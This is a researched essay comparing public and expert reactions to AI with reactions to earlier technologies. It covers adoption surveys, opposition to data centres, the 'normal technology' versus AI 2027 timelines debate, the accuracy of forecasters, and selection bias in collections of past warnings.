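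| AI | Adults who used it in the past month | 64% around the start of 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 |

Verasight says that television reached 65 per cent in late 1950, but only about 9 per cent of American households had a set that year. The internet figure comes from Pew's long-running series, which gives about 60 per cent for 2002. Gallup's figure for March 2002 was 69 per cent, which would shorten the internet's time to reach 65 per cent to 9 years.

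The comparison makes AI's adoption look more impressive than it is. A family that wanted a television in 1950 had to spend several weeks' pay, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, and only 3 per cent of Verasight's non-users gave cost as a reason for not using AI. AI also spread over existing networks and devices people already owned. The two technologies in the table that took longest were the ones for which much of that equipment had to be built or sold. People who owned a television usually watched it most evenings, while someone who asks a chatbot one question in a month counts as an AI user.

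The starting date matters as much. Engineers had demonstrated television in the 1920s, and Apple added Siri, an AI voice assistant, to its phones in 2011. If the count starts with Siri, AI took 14 years.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared adoption more carefully, using surveys with similar questions. They found that 39 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text or images, in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers about 20 per cent after three years. AI has probably spread faster than either, though by a smaller factor than Verasight's headline comparison suggests.

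Growth in AI use may have slowed since then. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 59 per cent of Americans had asked a chatbot a question in the past month, and about four months later the share was 60 per cent. Between Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The second survey took place in summer, when students were on holiday, so the fall may be temporary. It also covers a much shorter period than the one over which American farmers gave up the telephone.

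Most Americans use AI and most of them have complaints about it, so the third prediction has held so far. But they are selective about what they accept from AI. In March 2026 only 21 per cent told Quinnipiac that they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, 81 per cent would still want both to read them. Eighty per cent would refuse a job in which an AI program was their supervisor. Among people who don't use AI, 48 per cent told Verasight that they had found no use for it and 37 per cent that they didn't trust it.

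### Who objects to data centres

Workers in threatened trades have resisted AI, as the fourth prediction implies. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. But opposition has spread well beyond people who fear for their work. Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent of white-collar workers and 73 per cent of blue-collar workers thought AI would reduce job opportunities, although it threatens their jobs to different degrees.

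The opposition is most visible in disputes over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In February–March 2026, Annenberg found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Four months later, 61 per cent did. Opposition rose by 12.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1) among the people it interviewed both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. Their opinion of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same period.

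In the first of the two surveys, 29 per cent of adults worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. At least 20 per cent of adults opposed data centres without having that worry. Retired people have no job to lose, and 57 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over opposed a new data centre by the summer.

Most opponents of data centers give local reasons. When Quinnipiac offered them a list, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The figures were lower in a survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, where people explained their reasons in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. In AP-NORC's *Public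 attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 41 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern rose over the following year.

Opponents of data centres are usually more like the people of Montreal who had telegraph wires over their streets than like the croppers. Some of them would object to any large, noisy building that used a lot of water. Their opposition affects AI companies much as opposition to AI itself would, because the companies can't run AI without data centres.

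In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, by Talking Points Memo's count. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to a ban in Ohio. The count is broad and includes a Kansas measure about battery storage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls found majorities against local data centres in cities, suburbs and rural areas. More than half of voters called the issue a major factor in their vote, though it was not the most important one.

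Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo think the issue helped the Democrats win Congress. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But people may also have adopted the position of candidates they already liked. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on President Trump, with the cost of living as the main grievance, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a national vote on AI.

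### Is the public showing normalcy bias?

The best evidence for normalcy bias is that people expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. People surveyed in American earthquake zones likewise expected another earthquake but not damage to their own house.

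Yet both answers could be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would still be right to think theirs was safe. To show bias, a researcher would have to find that people in occupations exposed to AI underestimated their own risk. The share of workers concerned about their own job has also risen, from only 21 per cent in April 2025.

People may also be mistaking AI for something familiar, as residents of Denver mistook a flood warning for a cinema advertisement. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 adults to compare AI's importance with that of earlier innovations. According to a short summary by Mordi, most ranked it with the smartphone, others with electricity or the steam engine, and some with the digital camera. The survey also found that 45 per cent thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact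 answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Both beliefs are wrong, because a chatbot composes its answers afresh. Someone who thinks of AI as a large reference book has less reason to take warnings about it seriously. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that 79 per cent of voters felt they controlled technology, the same share as nearly 30 years earlier.

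But most Americans say they believe the warnings about AI. In March 2026, 51 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 per cent said it was developing more slowly. Large majorities also say they are concerned about human survival and want AI to develop at a slower pace.

Most people who say they fear for human survival still use chatbots, and they have tended to rank AI low among their political priorities. A sceptic might conclude that they aren't really afraid. In December 2025, online panels surveyed by Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. This ranking is better evidence for the sceptic than chatbot use is. One person who gives up ChatGPT does almost nothing to make the world safer, so people can keep using it and still be afraid, much as the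 people near Mount St. Helens stayed at home while following the news closely. Ranking issues at least forces people to weigh AI against other concerns, such as the price of food.

People can tell a pollster they support regulation without giving anything up, so their support is weaker evidence of conviction. In September 2026, 86 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Mentioning the delay made the question more demanding, but respondents did not have to say what they would give up. Votes against data centres are stronger evidence that people will act, although mostly because of worries about bills and water. The Blue Rose ranking predates most of 2026, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that AI may have moved up the list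 since then.

### Whether the worry is proportionate

Americans' expectations of AI vary by area, which is some evidence against the charge that they are overreacting. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect in 13 areas, more people expected harm than good in 12 of them. The exception was medical research, where 57 per cent expected AI to help and only 16 per cent expected it to do harm. People in a general panic would probably not make that distinction, but people who do make it can still exaggerate the danger in most areas.

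Massey and Wu could compare the probability each person gave with the correct one, but polls on AI usually don't allow this comparison. They measure how concerned people are, and a person can be very concerned about an unlikely danger or fairly relaxed about a likely one. Experts also still disagree about the correct probability.

Many people's answers to polls about AI probably reflect partly whom they trust, not just the evidence. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Between the two surveys, a Republican who supported the AI industry replaced a Democrat in the White House. This probably explains the reversal better than anything the AI systems did, since both groups were living with the same technology. The reversal doesn't show that either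 party is now wrong about the danger.

Pollsters could test whether the public is too calm or too alarmed about jobs by asking people for the probability of specific events, such as American unemployment passing 10 per cent before 2030. They could ask the same people every year and compare the answers with what happened. This would take years, and pollsters could not check forecasts of human extinction in the same way.

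## How experts have reacted to AI

AI experts disagree about whether earlier technologies are a guide to AI. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and improve so quickly that history stops being useful. Many of these experts have attached dates and probabilities to their predictions, and enough of the dates have passed to show who was wrong and in which direction.

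### The case for a normal technology

The best-known case for relying on history comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal technology" they mean a general-purpose tool like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control and whose effects arrive at the pace of diffusion. They expect those effects to be profound but slow. Their argument about the economy runs roughly as follows:

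1. AI changes society when people use it, not when researchers improve it.
2. Between a better method and widespread use, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each of these takes time.
3. Where mistakes are costly, safety concerns and regulation slow things further.
4. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to get through these stages, and most of the obstacles lie outside the technology, so better AI will not remove them.

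Therefore even rapid progress in AI research will change the economy gradually.

Self-driving cars show the gap between methods and products most clearly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they took more than two decades to develop because they had to practise on real roads, where an error can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think exam results mislead people for a similar reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling, rather than the work lawyers do every day.

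On safety, they cite their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. When the health software company Epic tried a more complex tool to predict sepsis, it looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. These examples are good evidence about hospitals and courts, but weaker evidence about office work, where a bad first draft does little harm.

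Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that counting users exaggerates diffusion. In August 2024, about two in five American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on a later example. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users were using its more capable "reasoning" models on a given day.

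They rely mainly on Paul David's history of electric factories as evidence of long delays in the past. Three or four technologies make a small reference class, and people had to work out how to use each one. Critics dispute whether AI will depend on people for this in the same way.

### Replies, and some common ground

In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, a leading company automates coding and then AI research during 2027. By the end of the year, the company has a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every mental task.

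Alexander (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that their main disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. He and his colleagues expected this to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

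Other critics object to comparing AI with past technologies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Slow adoption is also better evidence about institutions than about the technology they are adopting. A technology could take forty years to spread and still do something no earlier technology did, such as doing all work more cheaply than people can.

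Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by comparing AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working alone. Chess is a difficult case for them. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer. For some years these teams could beat a computer alone, but eventually the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think that chess, unlike most work, rewards fast calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

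Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to forecast as well as anything could. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they had meant trained teams with computers, not unaided human brains. They think chance sets a limit on forecasting that such teams have nearly reached. This can be tested, and by 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was projecting that language models would match the best human forecasters in about mid-2027. Persuasion is harder to test, because most experiments measure whether people change their opinions, not whether they act against their interests.

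In the same essay they explained that they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement because a system that improves its own design would still have to wait for clinical trials, regulators and cautious customers. But they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. They also wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because they predict slow effects, not slow research. That is consistent, but it means that the evidence that arrives fastest can't count against their thesis. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

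In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if anyone built and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. They defined this as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and that current AI should not control critical systems.

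They also agreed on some forecasts. They thought AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, within a few years, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That last forecast may have been too cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many had machine-checked proofs, though OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. How far this counts as independent discovery depends on how much people contributed.

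Since then, Narayanan has stated the thesis more conditionally. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. The talk's outline includes a section on why he isn't losing sleep over that possibility. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance* (Narayanan and Kapoor), he and Kapoor also argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the study behind the essay, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how close AI is to doing research, and they are weak evidence about the next generation of models.

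Both sides now accept that AI could change in a way that would make past technologies no longer a guide to it. They disagree about whether that change is coming soon, and arguments about electricity can't settle that disagreement.

### Forecasts that were too low

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

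The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
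| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 9 per cent chance do happen, so one such surprise proves little. If the four questions had been independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four results, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models raised the scores on all four questions, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters underestimated progress, but the table can't show how much they would underestimate it next time.

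A later survey had more accurate results. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the outcomes:

| | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
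| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people were mostly junior AI professionals who found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they did not consistently overestimate progress, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Respondents who expected such machines later were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner, so a year of results gave little reason to prefer either group.

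### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, made the best-known forecast that overestimated AI's progress. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed, and radiology is still a well-paid career. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to an essay by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress.

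Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the profession. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared in 2023, using AI to help read mammograms cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 per cent without reducing the number of cancers they found. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

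Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Many AI tools also look for a single condition, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything wrong in the scan. Demand for scans has grown too, so radiologists could work faster without hospitals needing fewer of them. Patients may also slow the shift to AI, since most Americans want a person to read their scans even if an AI tool reads them too.

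Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end. People can still lose their jobs to it, because an employer can dismiss half its translators and have the other half check the machine's work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that translators and copywriters have lost a substantial number of jobs.

### Grading AI 2027

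The AI Futures Project filled AI 2027 with specific predictions so that people could check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
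| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

To project the delay forward, they divide the scenario's timetable by the pace:

time until an event = time the scenario allowed ÷ pace of progress

The scenario's rapid rise to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), around the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

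The 65 per cent figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Weighting all fifteen equally gives 75 per cent, but seven concern computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up its own development, and that this was at only 17 per cent of the forecast. One of the forecasters explained on the AI Futures Project blog that their starting estimate had been too high. They had made it before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

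In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The figure may have changed partly because they dropped older predictions from the calculation. Their biggest error was expecting far more Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, though they now wonder whether they chose a poor measure. The scenario also had China merging its AI companies' efforts into a national project by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

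The scenario in AI 2027 was not what its authors considered most likely. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. AI 2027 was therefore too fast, but its authors never thought the scenario was more likely than not, so quoting it as a failed prediction for 2027 misrepresents their view.

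The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025. The score means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It says he was wrong that American companies would keep a lasting lead through secret methods, but leaves open his forecast of AGI by 2027.

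### Bias, hype or simpler causes?

The forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the world to stay as it is, therefore doesn't easily explain the low AI forecasts, because it should have led the forecasters to underestimate other technologies too.

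Hype also doesn't fully explain the forecasts in AI 2027. AI 2027 was too optimistic about coding benchmarks and company valuations, but slightly too pessimistic about revenue. People who are merely excited about a technology would likely overestimate its sales too.

Some errors had more ordinary causes. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that AI able to transform the economy would most likely arrive around 2050. Two years later she moved the date to 2040. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, she had assumed AI methods would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Her figure came mainly from research on an old image-recognition task,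 where researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had said this was the part of her estimate she was least sure of.

Flaws in a question or benchmark can also cause forecasting errors. The 2025 survey gave respondents a revenue figure for OpenAI that was several months out of date. With the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still far below it. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that an audit had found many problems whose tests reject correct solutions.

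The effect of financial interest is harder to assess. AI companies gain investment and attention when people believe their products will soon be extremely powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book based on their thesis. But the 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy, and its participants' forecasts about AI were still wrong. Readers can't tell from a forecaster's interests whether a forecast is too high or too low.

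The gap between what AI can do and how people use it explains more of the large errors. Hinton based advice about a profession on a forecast about reading images. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his account of the technology eerily accurate but say he was mostly wrong about its social effects, which he has conceded. The 2025 survey respondents and AI 2027 both overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, at least by the measure they chose. In the 1960s, Herbert Simon treated what machines could do and their social effects as separate questions. He expected machines that could do any job but did not expect mass unemployment.

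These errors support Narayanan and Kapoor, who stress this gap, but revenue growth fits their view less well. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even enthusiasts expected, which suggests that some kinds of use can spread quickly. However, revenue measures what customers pay, not whether AI has made them more productive.

### Timelines in 2026

In 2026, expert forecasts still differed by decades. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The Decoder reported in May that he put the chance of this happening without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent.

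The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

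| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor without people | about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | even chance by mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
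| Narayanan and Kapoor | People still outperform AI in many jobs | for at least 50 years |

Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a pause or a new law would push the dates back. The milestones also differ, and automating coding is much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job. But definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, because strong AGI would by definition leave few jobs in which people outperform machines, and Kokotajlo's median for it in November 2025 was 2030. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

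The forecasts differ partly because nobody has a good measurement of the present. Kokotajlo's simplest model starts from how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, which Lifland and colleagues call coding uplift. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20:

months to go = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 for August 2026, which puts the date about 21 months later, in May 2028. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.2 at most, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029. A survey of Anthropic's staff had averaged 4, which moves the date to September 2027. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's estimate would give early 2030. All of these dates depend on the doubling continuing, which nobody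 can verify in advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy so far therefore gives little basis for choosing which experts to trust about those risks. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

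## What the earlier cases share and how well analogies forecast

The table answers the same five questions for farm machinery, the telegraph, the telephone and the computer.

| | Farm machinery | Telegraph | Telephone | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reacted, and how do we know? | Labourers, farmers, horse breeders: riot records, advertisements, farm statistics | Crowds, journalists, merchants: newspapers, cotton prices | Managers, subscribers, operators: headlines, company archives, censuses | Public, politicians, experts: polls, official reports, forecasts |
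| What did they fear or hope? | Feared losing winter work and depending on manufacturers | Hoped for peace and trade; feared monopoly and nervous strain | Complained mildly about manners; feared for operators' jobs | Hoped for faster science; feared mass unemployment and loss of privacy |
| What did they do? | Attacked threshing machines; kept horses beside tractors for decades | Held parades; Britain nationalised the companies | Subscribed and chatted; many farmers later gave it up | Bought computers; printers struck; programmers repaired the Y2K bug |
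| What then happened? | Labourers lost winter work; tractors displaced workers mostly while other jobs were plentiful | Cotton trade grew more efficient; wars continued | Social life changed little; many operators ended up in worse jobs | Some trades vanished; mass unemployment did not come |
| Which error did they make? | Labourers made little; officials underestimated the tractor | Public overreacted to the first cable's success, then to its failure | Western Union and the Post Office underestimated demand | Authors of the 1964 memorandum overreacted; sceptics of 1987 gave up too soon |

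### Regularities and exceptions

All four technologies spread widely, but that tells us little, because nobody would have picked them as test cases if they had failed.

Two other patterns are more informative. At least one specific fear about each technology came true, including labourers' fear of losing their winter work and the fear of a telegraph monopoly. Experts also misjudged what would happen in each case, some expecting too much and others too little.

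Sweeping predictions did worse. The telegraph did not end war, the telephone did not end visiting, and computers had not caused mass unemployment by the end of the 1990s. A prediction about the whole of society needs more things to go as expected, so it would fail more often even if its author had reasoned just as carefully. These failures are therefore weak evidence that a fear deserves more trust because it names who will be hurt and how.

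Other supposed regularities have at least one exception. Americans took the telephone calmly, so alarm is not universal. Of these cases, only threshing machines set off a wave of violence. Adoption can also be reversed, as it was when farmers gave up their telephones. Tractors took decades to replace horses, but the Atlantic cable of 1866 changed the cotton trade almost at once.

What people said was also a poor guide to what they did. The sweeping memorandum of 1964 set off no wave of attacks on computers, while the labourers of 1830 had a much narrower complaint and attacked hundreds of machines. How displaced workers fared depended less on what people said or did than on whether other employers were hiring.

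### Which fears people remember

Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) quotes the manifesto that opened the first episode of the Pessimists Archive podcast. The manifesto's examples are the phone, the bicycle and the novel, and it continues, "We love them. The fears surrounding them were foolish." Such lists are compiled after the outcomes are known and include only fears that now look silly. They leave out fears that proved justified, such as those about asbestos.

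Supporters of the Pessimists Archive nevertheless treat it as evidence about AI. In an endorsement on the project's newsletter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether today's statements about human extinction would one day feature on the site. They might, but the site could never include an extinction warning that proved right, because no one would be alive to add it.

An early warning about leaded petrol deserved more attention. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded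 petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Asbestos took about as long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced dust controls in some factories in the 1930s and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Deane was right about the dust, though she did not know that it also caused cancer.

Although these products are poisons and the argument from precedent concerns machines, leaded petrol was celebrated as an improvement to the car engine. Anyone who excludes it needs a reason other than the harm it turned out to cause.

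Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite slant. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume European Environment Agency report with a chapter on leaded petrol, consists mostly of cases where governments had warnings and did nothing. The first volume's editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves and found 88 cases that critics of regulation and others had described as false alarms. They then checked each case against scientific reviews. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had acted and that scientists were later highly confident the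 danger was not real.

One of the real risks was acid rain, which PJ Media lists among the scares that never materialized. A 1996 US government assessment found that acid rain had not harmed most forests, but had harmed spruce and fir forests at high elevations. The alarm was therefore partly right, so it can't be accurately classified as simply true or false.

The figure of four in 88 is too low for judging fears in general. Hansen and Tickner left out alarms that no government acted on, including false ones such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that they counted some risks as real without demonstrated harm, for instance by treating a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. Even if he is right about many cases, some warnings on the list of supposed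 false alarms were sound.

A small example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose people have issued 100 warnings, of which 60 were false and 40 correct. One collector looks for foolish fears and finds half of the false alarms but only one in 20 of the correct warnings. Another looks for ignored warnings and finds half of the correct ones but only one in 20 of the false alarms.

| | All warnings | Collection of foolish fears | Collection of ignored warnings |
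|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Correct warnings | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Share that were false | 60% | 94% | 13% |

Every item in both collections is genuine. The general rule is

odds of a false alarm in the collection = true odds × (chance of including a false alarm ÷ chance of including a correct warning)

For the first collector, that is 1.5 × 10 = 15 false alarms for every correct warning. A reader who doesn't know how the collector chose the items can't work out the true odds from the list, however long it is.

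### Technologies that people held back

The argument from precedent also depends on opponents having failed, but sometimes they succeeded. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later phased the gases out almost entirely. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which made the gases easier to give up.

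Nuclear power is a less clear example. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and some writers blame excessive public fear. Hansen and Tickner point out that orders had collapsed before the accident. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, though public opposition also contributed.

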